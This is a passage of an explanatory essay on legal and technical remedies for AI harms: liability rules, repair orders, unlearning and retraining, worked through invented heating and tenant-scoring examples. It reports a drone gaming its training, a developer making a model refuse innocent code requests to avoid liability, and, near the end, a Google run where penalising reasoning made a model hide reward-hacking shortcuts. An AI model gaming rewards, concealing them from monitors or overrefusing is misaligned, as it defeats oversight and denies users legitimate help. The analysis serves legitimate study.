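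The order is an improvement, but it gives the first year's victims almost nothing. A repair order without damages could never persuade this company to act early, because the company would be choosing between paying $6 million now and having a 50% chance of paying the same $6 million later. Any extra deterrence has to come from what it pays on top of the repair, which can be very little. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054 to settle a federal case over discriminatory housing advertisements, and RealPage settled a federal antitrust case without a fine. A real order is also less certain than the one in this example, partly because claimants may trade it for cash.

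The order works better when the company strongly suspects a defect. Waiting costs $8 million if the defect exists, so the company will choose the early redesign if it thinks the defect is more than 75% likely to exist.

### Changing the claim rate and the repair cost

A 50% chance of paying two years' claims costs the company as much, on average, as paying one year's claims for certain. So if damages are the only remedy, the company will redesign the software before launch only if one year's claims would exceed the cost of the redesign. A year's claims would total $20 million if every victim claimed, so the company will pay for a $6 million redesign only if more than 30% of victims would claim.

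| Cost of repair | Claim rate needed for a repair before launch | Harm if the defect exists: damages only, 10% claim | Harm if the defect exists: damages and order, 10% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | Above 5% | $0 | $0 |
| $6m | Above 30% | $40m | $20m |
| $15m | Above 75% | $40m | $20m |
| $25m | No rate is high enough | $40m | $20m |

Surprisingly, the certain order doesn't lower any of the percentages in the second column. At a claim rate of 30%, the company that waits has a 50% chance of paying $6 million in first-year claims and $6 million for the repair, which works out at $6 million, the same as the early redesign. The order changes what happens after the first year and leaves the decision before launch where it was. (This exact result depends on the 50% probability.)

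If the repair costs $25 million, the company is right not to redesign early, because the expected harm is only $20 million. The order then costs $5 million more than the second-year harm it prevents.

### Multiplying the damages

If only some victims claim, a court could increase the damages for each claim. Shavell's formula multiplies damages by 1/q, where q is the fraction of the time that a company pays for the harm it causes. With a claim rate of 10%, each household that claims would receive $2,000 for its $200 loss, and the company would pay $20 million for a year of harm. It would then repair the defect after the first year to avoid paying another $20 million. Waiting would still have an expected cost of $13 million, which is half the combined $26 million for damages and repair. The company therefore pays for the redesign before launch, leaving no defect for the court to correct.

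Anything more than triple damages would have been enough here, but a court would need to know the repair cost to work that out. Multiplying damages by ten doesn't require that figure, because it only makes the company's bill equal to the harm.

The formula can make the company pay too much, because people who wouldn't fill in a form for $200 may well do it for $2,000. If the claim rate rises to 50%, the company pays $100 million for a year in which it did $20 million of harm. The government could avoid this by collecting the extra amount as a fine, so that each claimant still gets $200.

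American law also makes the multiplier hard to use. Damages above the victim's loss are usually *punitive damages*, which generally require outrageous conduct or reckless indifference to other people's rights, so a merely careless developer would not owe them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Tenfold damages on a $200 loss would be just within that limit, since $1,800 of the $2,000 would be punitive, but a claim rate of 5% would call for twentyfold damages. And in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, which is the harm the multiplier is meant to account for.

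### Companies that can't pay

Multiplied damages also fail if the company is too poor to pay them. If the heating company has total assets of $10 million, redesigning the software leaves it with $4 million for certain. Waiting gives it a 50% chance of keeping all $10 million and a 50% chance of losing everything, which is worth $5 million on average, so it waits. The tenfold damages change its decision only if it has more than $12 million in assets.

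Large developers can have the same problem when the potential harm exceeds their assets. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and reduces the risk from 2% to 1%. A $50 million programme reduces it to 0.5%. The extra $40 million would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $25 million in expected losses, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion.

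This affects the choice between the two main liability rules. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better when the harm could bankrupt the developer. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything after a catastrophe, however much it spent on safety. Under negligence, extra spending might convince a jury that the developer had been careful enough to owe nothing. In-house lawyers can also give management this reason to spend more on safety.

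A developer may behave even worse after the harm has happened. While it waits for a judgment that would bankrupt it, it has little left to lose, and a risky new product might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI developer in this position would race even faster.

Shavell reviews several ways to deal with companies that can't pay. The law can require liability insurance, which makes companies careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, compulsory insurance may make them less careful. The law can also hold liable a richer business that has some control over the company, such as an energy supplier that installs the heating software for its customers. Or the government can charge for the risk in advance. A firm with $100,000 can't pay for $1 million of pollution damage, but it can pay a $10,000 tax on a 1%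 chance of causing it.

A court order to shut down an AI system has an advantage when the developer is bankrupt. The developer can't pay for a repair or compensate anyone, but it can still switch the system off.

### Remedies that are too severe

Threatening every developer with a severe penalty causes problems when some risk remains after a developer has taken every sensible precaution. If a known repair is certain to work, the threat does little damage, because the developer makes the repair and avoids the penalty.

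The heating company's next product would save households $30 million in gas and earn the company $10 million before it pays for a $6 million safety redesign. Even after the redesign, there is a 10% chance of a different fault that would cost households $20 million. If the company must pay for that harm in full, its expected liability is $2 million, so it launches the product with an expected profit of $2 million. But if the fault would lead to an order that costs the company $60 million, perhaps because it would lose a model it also uses elsewhere, the expected cost is $6 million. The company then expects to lose $2 million and cancels the product, so households avoid $2 million of expected harm but miss out on $30 million in savings.

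The company cancels because it receives only part of the benefit but would bear all of the penalty. Ramakrishnan cites this kind of imbalance as an argument against strict liability for AI generally. Grants wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A heavily subsidised developer that is liable for every misuse of a piece of code still has a reason to make its model refuse to write that code, even if nearly everyone who asks for it has an innocent use. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest instead that, for innovations that benefit other people, the government set safety standards in advance and reduce liability, or in some situations remove it, for companies that meet them.

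Mistakes by courts can also make companies too cautious. Shavell explains that if a court might misjudge how careful a company was, the company may take more care than the law requires to leave a margin for error. The same applies to a developer that can't predict which faults a judge would consider serious enough to justify an order.

### Testing, logging and reporting

The example so far has assumed that the heating company can't find the defect before launch. If a reliable test is available for $500,000 and a repair order is certain, the company can spend $500,000 on the test and then face a 50% chance of needing the $6 million redesign. The expected total is $3.5 million, which is less than the $4 million cost of waiting. So a certain order can make a developer look for a defect even when it wouldn't pay for a redesign without knowing whether the defect exists.

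Orders are rarely certain. If the authorities have only a 25% chance of discovering the defect after the first year, the expected cost of waiting falls to $2.5 million. The company saves $1 million by not testing. It would be even less willing to test if the test left a written record that made discovery more likely.

Liability can discourage developers from testing their models, which Ramakrishnan regards as one of the most serious problems with relying on it to govern advanced AI. Test results can help plaintiffs prove that a product caused their injury. They can also show that the company knew about the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Yet society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

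On the other hand, test records can help a defendant. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and pointed to the safety scorecard it had published. Both sides rely on what happened inside the company. A developer that had run no tests would have had fewer records to hand over, but also less evidence to defend itself with.

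Liability can also influence how a developer releases a model. Ramakrishnan compares a model that people use through the developer's servers, which can log each request, with one that anyone can download. If a criminal uses the downloadable model in a cyberattack, the victims will find it harder to prove which model was involved. The developer therefore has a reason to make the model downloadable, which is the riskier option. Under negligence, a jury might hold that choice against the developer. Strict liability doesn't discourage the choice in this way, because the developer's reasons for it don't matter.

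**Leniency for self-reporting.** Once the heating company finds the defect in the first year's data, it can report it and pay $6 million for the repair. If it keeps quiet, it has a 25% chance of paying for the same repair and a 75% chance of paying only another $2 million in claims, for an expected cost of $3 million. A fine for concealment, waived for companies that report, would have to exceed $12 million to make reporting cheaper. If the share of first-year victims who claim rises from 10% to 50% whenever the defect becomes public, the fine would have to exceed $36 million.

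The US Environmental Protection Agency has a leniency policy along these lines. A company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the penalty. The agency may still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. For AI harms, a similar policy could waive fines and multiplied damages but still let victims claim for their actual losses. The heating example suggests that waiving a small fine wouldn't achieve much, because the company would worry mainly about victims' claims.

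**Evidence of later repairs.** A developer may also fear that fixing a model will look like an admission that the old version was defective. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't prove negligence or a defect by showing that the company later took a measure that would have made the injury less likely. The court may admit the evidence for other purposes, such as rebutting a company's claim that no repair was feasible.

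The protection has limits. It applies only to injuries that came before the repair, so someone harmed by the system after a botched update can use the update as evidence. Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it. A jury could therefore see the engineer's report explaining why the boilers ran in empty houses, even if it couldn't see evidence of the new software. The rule also doesn't stop a regulator from asking for the report or the software. It makes repairing a known defect safer but gives a developer little reason to look for unknown ones.

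### Prices, sanctions and safety rules

Damages and orders also influence developers in different ways. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, defines a price as a payment required for doing something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something it forbids. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of Cooter's article in the magazine *Regulation*, explains that the difference affects behaviour because a price rises gradually with the harm, while a sanction jumps from nothing to the full penalty as soon as a company crosses the legal line.

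People therefore respond to the size of a price and to where a sanction draws the line between legal and illegal conduct. If the claim rate for the heating defect doubles from 10% to 20%, developers with repair costs between $2 million and $4 million start to repair in advance. Doubling a sanction could change behavior much less. If a law requires the redesign and reliably imposes a $10 million fine on anyone who skips it, raising the fine to $20 million won't affect a company that already complies. Changing the law to require only a warning label would affect that company a great deal.

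Cooter concludes that officials should use sanctions when they know what behaviour they want but can't measure the harm, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know what behaviour they want. By this reasoning, strict liability is a price, while negligence and contempt of court for disobeying a repair order are sanctions. A judge who orders the wrong repair therefore can't rely on the size of the penalty to correct the mistake.

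A regulator that sets rules before launch has a similar difficulty. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows how much harm companies do on average but can't tell the dangerous ones from the safe ones, so it has to hold them all to one standard. If it makes every heating developer run the same tests, a developer that supplies 1,000 homes will test too much and one that supplies a million will test too little. Liability lets each company use what it knows about its own product, but a company will take too little care if it can avoid lawsuits or can't pay the damages.

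The best policy in the model is often to combine regulation and liability. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would without liability, so that every company takes some care, and the more dangerous companies take further care to avoid paying damages. If lawsuits are very unlikely or companies have very few assets, liability adds nothing, and the best policy is regulation alone. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) adds administrative costs to the comparison and suggests that health and environmental hazards often need direct regulation.

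A repair order regulates a company after its system has caused harm. The judge can study that system and the harm, and so can tailor the order to the company rather than to the average developer, but the order comes too late to protect the first victims. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel (2023) also warns that companies might do more than regulations sensibly require just to avoid being sued if liability is tied to their regulatory duties, as it was in the EU proposals of the time.

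### Proposals for AI

Much of the argument is about which liability rule to apply. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that many laws depend on a wrongdoer's intent, and an AI program has no intentions in the human sense. They would judge the people and companies behind it by objective standards such as reasonable care. A company designing a chatbot would have to choose its training material carefully, test for risks, filter harmful output and keep the system up to date. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, agree that courts can often judge conduct without seeing inside the model. But they doubt that one rule can suit everything from chatbots to self-driving cars, and would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the setting.

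The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for the most advanced systems. He argues that under negligence law a developer is liable only if it left out a reasonable precaution, so nobody pays if a model does something that current science could neither predict nor prevent. Because some catastrophes would be too large for any company to pay for, he would also use punitive damages to charge developers after smaller accidents for the catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused.

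Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. Courts have said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. In the lawsuits Ramakrishnan examined, each developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict. Ramakrishnan would still make these cases easier to bring. If a model malfunctions in an obvious way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the victim's family could put the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

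The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much harm developers pay for. In Shavell's model, either rule can lead a company to take the right level of care, but under negligence a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it sells too much of a risky product. Strict liability corrects this if the court sets the damages correctly and the company can pay them.

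To discourage concealment, Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause, or if they don't hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had not used outside experts. In the heating example, with a 25% chance of discovery, the penalty for not testing would have to exceed $8 million before the company bought the $500,000 test. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, with independent parties checking that they do.

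### What researchers have measured

The results of the heating example follow from its assumptions, and the models by Shavell and Cooter are also theoretical. They predict the direction in which a remedy should change a developer's behavior, usually with good reason, but they can't predict how much a real company will change. Companies may care about their reputation or the safety of their users, and managers don't always calculate the costs of their choices.

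Ramakrishnan cites, second-hand, some evidence from other industries. Several studies found that reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they might have to pay. If that holds for AI, the model understates the effect of a public trial and overstates the effect of a quiet settlement. A study of car recalls found that investigations by injured people's lawyers had directly helped to start some of them. After the United States protected vaccine manufacturers from most liability, research revived and several new vaccines won approval, which fits the prediction that heavy liability can drive out useful products.

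For AI, nobody has measured the most important numbers: what share of the people harmed by AI systems claim compensation, how much more testing a developer does when it faces higher damages or a likely repair order, and how many tests developers avoid for fear of creating evidence. The incident counts by Xiao and colleagues can't supply these numbers, because they record what companies did after a harm became public and have no comparison group of companies that faced a different remedy.

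## Finding the fault and repairing a model that stays in use

A rejected tenant who complains usually knows only that her score looks wrong. Several faults could have produced it, and repairing the wrong one may cost a lot without helping the next applicant.

### Six places to look

Suppose an applicant gets a score of 30 from the invented tenant-scoring company. The company's log shows that the model received two eviction filings and no late payments, so it deducted 50 points from 80. The court file contains only one case, which the judge dismissed. The landlord had amended the paperwork, and the software that fetches court records counted the amendment as a second filing. When an engineer corrects the count, the score rises to 55, which is still below the threshold of 60, so this repair alone would not get her the apartment.

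The other 25 points need a different explanation. The table lists a test for each possible fault, with invented results.

| Suspected fault | Test | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | Compare the logged inputs with the court file, correct them and rerun the score | The score changes from 30 to 55 |
| Training data | Add the outcome of each court case to the training records and retrain | The deduction for a dismissed case falls from 25 to 4 |
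| Labels (the outcomes the model learns to predict) | Check 500 tenancies marked as failures against the rent ledgers | 100 of the 500 tenants had paid everything |
| Objective (what training rewards) | Keep the data and labels, but raise the penalty for wrongful rejections and retrain | The deduction falls from 25 to 12 |
| Threshold | Look up how accepted tenants with scores from 50 to 59 turned out | 95% paid their rent, almost as many as above 60 |
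| Use outside the intended purpose | Compare the error rate for the kind of tenant the company designed the score for with the rate for this landlord's applicants | Errors are common only among this landlord's applicants |

Faulty labels are easy to miss because the model can still look very accurate. Suppose the company marked a tenancy as a failure whenever the landlord filed for eviction, whatever the court decided. Some landlords file against their tenants routinely, so a tenant with one dismissed case may well face another. The model would predict filings correctly and still be wrong about who pays the rent. A higher accuracy figure wouldn't help, because the company would calculate it from the same labels.

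A faulty objective can also produce behaviour that makes sense only to someone who knows how the training worked. Lemley and Casey describe a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. When it neared the edge, it started to turn round and leave. The engineers eventually realised that they had switched it off and carried it back inside whenever it left, so leaving had become a way to get closer to the centre. Changing the procedure and retraining the drone would have revealed this, whereas inspecting its motors or maps would not.

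A weakness of the threshold test is that landlords rejected most people who scored below 60, so nobody knows how those tenancies would have gone. The few they accepted may have had a guarantor or an excellent reference, which would make the 95% too high. The company could get better evidence by asking some landlords to accept a random sample of applicants just below the threshold, perhaps with a guarantee against unpaid rent.

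Retraining a small scoring model takes minutes or hours, so the company can do it several times to find a fault. That is impractical with a large language model. One alternative is *training data attribution*, which estimates how much a given part of the training data affected a particular output. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), Christina Lee explains it with two kinds of material that are probably in GPT-4's training data. The Federalist Papers should get a higher attribution score than a programming library's documentation when a user asks for a speech in the style of the American founders, and a lower one when the user asks for code. Lee describes the research as young, so a high score is better treated as a lead than as proof.

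### When the people are at fault

Sometimes the problem is how people use a system. The FTC accused Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, of misusing facial recognition to look for shoplifters. Lee recounts that 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but most of the stores with the system were in other areas. Staff sometimes took harsher action than the system recommended. One employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

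Lee separates the tool from its use by imagining that the tool had been perfectly accurate and unbiased. The false matches would disappear, but Rite Aid would still have watched non-white customers more closely, and its staff would still have overreacted. The same exercise works for the tenant score. A landlord who treats every score below 60 as proof of dishonesty and warns other landlords about the applicant could do the same with an accurate, unbiased score.

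A system may have no learned fault to find. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of using software that asked applicants for their date of birth and automatically rejected those above a certain age. The settlement dealt with age discrimination rather than the particular software. Lee thinks this was right, because an order against age discrimination also covers a recruiter who does the same thing by hand.

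Courts may have trouble asking such questions because of how engineers divide up systems. *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) explains that computer scientists define a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, so that nobody else has to know what happens inside. Complex software would be almost impossible to build without this practice, called *abstraction*, but it also implies a division of responsibility. If the tenant-scoring company defines its model as something that turns a count of filings into a score, then whether the count should include dismissed cases seems to be someone else's responsibility.

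Selbst and colleagues want courts to examine these boundaries instead of accepting them. Their example of a court accepting them is *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The court could have asked about the training data, but instead it warned that the tool might contain errors and allowed judges to use it as long as the result didn't determine the sentence. Selbst and colleagues also point out that courts are able to examine the boundaries, since they already question design choices in product-liability cases.

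### Who can change the faulty part

A landlord can change its own threshold, ask a person to review the result, or stop using the score, but it can't change the 25-point deduction. The software company can make that change, which would reach several hundred landlords at once. If the error is in the court records, the company may have to wait for the data supplier to correct them.

Many systems have more layers than this. Suppose the company pays to use another firm's large language model to extract the outcome of each case from court documents. The model misreads one county's standard form and records dismissed cases as judgments for the landlord. The company can give the model clearer instructions, check its answers or stop sending it that county's forms. It can't change the model itself, which belongs to a supplier with thousands of other customers, most of them outside housing.

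*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) maps the organisations in AI supply chains, from data centre owners and data suppliers to the companies that deal with the public. It argues that these chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that make failures easy to isolate and correct in other industries. Data from a finished product can flow back to a supplier and become training material for the next model. Different sources can also lead to the same output, so an investigator may not be able to trace an output back to a single source.

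The company at the end of the chain may not know that anything is wrong. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons: suppliers keep what they know about risks confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when components from different suppliers work together. The misread county form could easily be an example of the last, because the supplier never tested its model on eviction paperwork and the tenant-scoring company assumed that a model good at reading contracts could read a court form.

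A repair by the supplier can also affect people who had no part in the harm. Lee imagines a language model that produces sex discrimination in a tool for screening CVs but works well in a tool for summarising emails. If a court took the model away, both tools would stop working. This matters less if the other customers can easily switch models. A company that customised the model only with written instructions could probably move to a competitor's fairly easily, but one that trained it further would have to repeat much of that work.

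Even finding these customers can be hard. Lee mentions that technology companies sometimes use a "scream test", switching a component off briefly to see who complains. A judge would presumably ask for a list of customers first. The list might show that the tenant-scoring company can fix its own use of the model in a week, while a change by the supplier would require thousands of other companies to retest their products.

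### Repairs that leave the model alone

The least disruptive repairs leave the model's parameters unchanged. The table lists the main options roughly by how much they disrupt the system. The times and costs are illustrative guesses for the tenant-scoring company, except where the table mentions a language model.

| Repair | What it changes | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Individual decisions | Days to set up, then about $10 a case |
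| Changed threshold | The score an applicant needs | Minutes for each landlord, almost free |
| Output filter | Which results reach the landlord | Days to set up, then very little |
| Barred input | Which facts reach the model | Days or weeks of engineering |
| Fine-tuning | The parameters, usually by a little | Days or weeks, mainly to prepare examples |
| Unlearning | The parameters, to remove the effect of chosen data | From minutes to nearly a full retraining |
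| Retraining | All the parameters | Hours for the score, months for a large language model |

**Human review** lets a person look at the file and overrule the score. Suppose landlords reject 20,000 of the 100,000 applicants the company scores each year, and 3,000 of those rejected have a dismissed case and deserved to pass. If a review takes 20 minutes and the reviewer costs $30 an hour, reviewing every rejection costs $200,000 a year. Reviewing only the 3,000 would cost $30,000, but a company that can pick them out automatically could also stop deducting points for dismissed cases. Review therefore works best as a stopgap, or for faults nobody can describe precisely enough to program a fix.

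Review also slows decisions, and an applicant may lose the apartment while she waits. Reviewers who see the score first may agree with it by default. The company can test for this by mixing into their ordinary work 100 applications that the model rejected but that clearly deserve to pass, then counting how many rejections the reviewers overturn. If they overturn only 30, adding human review has not repaired much of the problem.

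**Changed threshold.** Lowering the threshold for everyone also admits applicants with several late payments, as in the one-line version of the score. Setting different thresholds for different groups is more precise. Lee cites Hardt, Price and Srebro, who showed that adjusting a biased model's outputs, without retraining it, can satisfy some definitions of fairness. One of their definitions, equal opportunity, would require that, among applicants who would pay their rent, landlords accept the same share of each group.

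In the tenant case, a threshold of 35 for applicants with one dismissed filing would exactly cancel the 25-point deduction. Separate thresholds are harmless when the groups are defined by court records, but setting one for each race could itself be illegal discrimination. Lee also warns that a model often cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. To test the repair, the company would use data from after the change to compare acceptance rates among reliable tenants in each group.

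An **output filter** checks the model's result before anyone acts on it. The tenant-scoring company could hold back any recommendation to reject an applicant with a dismissed case, and a chatbot company could block answers that contain somebody's home address. Filters are quick to install and easy to remove if they cause trouble. But they don't change the model, so anyone with a copy can run it without the filter.

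A test of the filter has to count both the wrongful rejections it misses and the applications it delays by mistake. Suppose it catches 95% of the 3,000 wrongful rejections but also mistakenly holds up 1% of the other 97,000 applications. It then misses 150 people who were wrongly rejected and needlessly delays 970 others. Reporting only the 95% would leave out those 970, who are most of the people the filter failed.

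The company can bar an input by stopping a fact from reaching the model, for example by leaving dismissed cases out of the count. The engineers have to be careful about what they send instead, because some models treat a blank as a warning sign. Sending "unknown" could then be worse for the applicant than sending a zero.

Barring an input is less reliable if the company then retrains a more complicated version of the model. Tenants who have been through an eviction case may have moved more often, so the retrained model could use the number of previous addresses as a substitute for the barred input. To check for this, the company can try to predict from the remaining inputs which applicants have a dismissed case. If the predictions are much better than chance, those inputs still contain the information. The company should then compare applicants who are alike in everything relevant to paying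 rent and see whether those with a dismissed case still get lower scores.

### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* continues the training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It suits the language model that misreads the county's court form. Someone collects 2,000 of the forms, writes down the correct outcome of each, and trains the model on them. At three minutes a form, preparing the examples takes 100 hours, probably longer than the training. Some suppliers let a customer fine-tune a private copy without changing anyone else's version.

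Lee recommends fine-tuning when a general-purpose model behaves unlawfully in some settings but not in others, because fine-tuning can target the bad behaviour. It is the wrong remedy if the developer broke the law by collecting the training data, because the model keeps the improvement from training on, say, someone's medical records even after it stops repeating them.

The main danger is that fixing one error makes the model worse at something else. Fine-tuning on many dismissed cases could make it report dismissals too readily. A fair test would use forms the model hasn't seen, from this county and others, and would include genuine judgments against tenants. If the model now recognises 98% of dismissals instead of 60%, but only 90% of judgments instead of 97%, landlords will miss more real evictions, and technical tests can't settle whether that is acceptable.

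### Exact unlearning

If the problem is that the company should never have used certain records, it may have to remove what the model learned from them. *Exact unlearning* does this by retraining, but it arranges the training in advance so that only part of the system needs the work. The best-known method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, which Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. With 20 shards it works like this:

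1. The company divides the training records at random into 20 equal groups, called shards. Each record goes into only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models share nothing during training.
3. Within each shard, it adds the records in batches, called slices, and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To score an applicant, it runs all 20 models and combines their answers, for example by taking the average.
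5. To delete a record, it finds the shard and slice that contained it, goes back to the copy saved before that slice, and repeats the training from there without the record.

The other 19 models never saw the record, so they can stay as they are. The method counts as exact because the company could have ended up with the same new system if it had never held the record. The company can show that the removal worked by producing its training logs, so nobody has to guess what is left of the record inside the model.

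With 20 shards, one deletion requires the company to retrain at most 5% of the system. The saving shrinks quickly as requests arrive. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 19/20, so the expected share of shards affected by n deletions is

1 − (1 − 1/20)^n

For 50 deletions this comes to about 92%, or between 18 and 19 of the 20 shards.

| Random deletions | 20 shards | 100 shards | 1,000 shards |
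|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 4.9% |

The figures in the table apply if the company waits and handles the deletions together. If it handled 50 requests one at a time, each would require up to 5% of a full training run, and the total could reach two and a half full runs. Slices reduce this retraining by an amount that depends on where the deleted records are.

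More shards make deletion faster but give each model less data to learn from. A company with 30 million lease outcomes could split them into 1,000 shards of 30,000 records each, which may be plenty for a simple score. A model that had to learn a language from its shard would lose much more accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA made deletion 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. On a harder image task, deletion was only 1.36 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy.

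Random deletions are a good model of individual privacy requests, but a court is more likely to be concerned with a whole dataset. Suppose one supplier collected its records illegally, and they make up 5% of the training data. If the company spread those records randomly across all 20 shards, it has to retrain every model. If it kept each supplier's records in a separate shard, it can switch off one model and keep the other 19. A company that doesn't trust a supplier has a reason to keep its data in a separate shard from the start.

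SISA can't be added to a model that the company has already trained in the ordinary way. It also wouldn't remove the 25-point deduction, because all 20 models would have learned it from thousands of tenancies.

### Approximate unlearning

Developers of large language models mostly study *approximate unlearning*, which changes the finished model instead of repeating the training. A common method trains the model to do badly on the material it should forget while continuing to train it normally on other material. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but it doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

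*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several standard tests of unlearning. MUSE checks whether a model still repeats the text of Harry Potter books and news articles or knows what was in them. RWKU tests knowledge of 200 famous people. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

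The results can look impressive at first. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP in 2024, used their own unlearning method to reduce a model's score on the biology questions from 64% to 31%, when guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad general-knowledge test fell only from 58% to 57%. Its performance fell more in related subjects such as basic virology, which a student might have good reasons to ask about.

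However, a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, restored 88% of models' original accuracy on facts they had supposedly unlearned. At the 2025 ICLR conference, Zhang and colleagues reported that when unlearning methods also tried to protect a model's other abilities, the model kept on average 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. That figure rose to 83% after an ordinary technical change of the kind companies make before putting a model into service, so a deployer could undo the repair by accident.

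Later work has reached similar conclusions. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found that high forgetting scores can create a false sense of security, because the usual tests use straightforward questions and users may ask less straightforward ones. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, selective forgetting is possible, but most methods have to trade completeness and robustness against practicality.

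The choice of test therefore matters a lot. Anyone judging such a repair should ask an independent team to try to recover the information, and to try again after the developer updates or compresses the model. Ideally, the team would also have a model that never saw the data for comparison. Training one may be too expensive when the model is large, but a smaller model trained with and without the data could at least show whether the method works in principle.

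Looking inside the model can help, but it has its own problems. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) introduces a way to estimate how accessible knowledge remains after the model has supposedly forgotten it. The paper warns against treating the result as a certificate of deletion. It also warns against training a model to do well on the measure, since this might change the result without removing the knowledge.

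The information may also exist outside the model, because many products let a language model search documents or consult notes from earlier conversations. If the company removes a tenant's eviction case from the parameters but leaves it in the searchable documents, the next user may still get it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that tests of the model alone can't show that information is gone from these outside stores or that it won't return after later updates.

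For now, approximate unlearning seems most useful when a modest reduction in harm is worthwhile and nobody will rely on complete removal. It might make a chatbot repeat a private address less often, but it is a poor basis for telling a court that the address is gone. A small model such as the tenant score doesn't need it, since the company can retrain the model.

### Retraining from the beginning

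Full retraining replaces every parameter. It is the most reliable way to remove particular records from a model, provided that the company leaves them out and doesn't start from a copy of the old model. The tenant-scoring company could retrain its model in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

Retraining won't correct a fault in the labels, the objective or the data unless the company fixes that fault first. If the company still labels every eviction filing as a failed tenancy, the new model will learn much the same deduction as the old one. Fixing the fault may take far longer than the training. For example, checking 10,000 tenancies against rent ledgers at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

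A new model will also change decisions unrelated to the complaint. Suppose it gives a different answer for 4,000 of 100,000 applicants, and 3,000 of them are the wrongly rejected tenants. The other 1,000 results changed for some other reason, and some of those will be new rejections. Before the switch, the company should run both models on the same past applications and have someone read a sample of the cases where the results differ.

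### Removing the sign and keeping the fault

A repair that involves training can fail in a way that looks like success. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google. Google trains models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention the shortcut there. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

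Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). But features of the answers that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, according to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

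If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the total number of shortcuts, there were roughly 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google also did a similar run in which the scoring no longer covered the reasoning, and there the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

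The tenant-scoring company could make the same mistake. Suppose a language model writes a short explanation for each rejection, and the company fine-tunes it with a penalty whenever the explanation mentions a dismissed eviction case. Within a week, the explanations might use phrases such as "insufficient rental history" instead, while the company continues to reject the same people. The applicants would be worse off because they would no longer know what to complain about.

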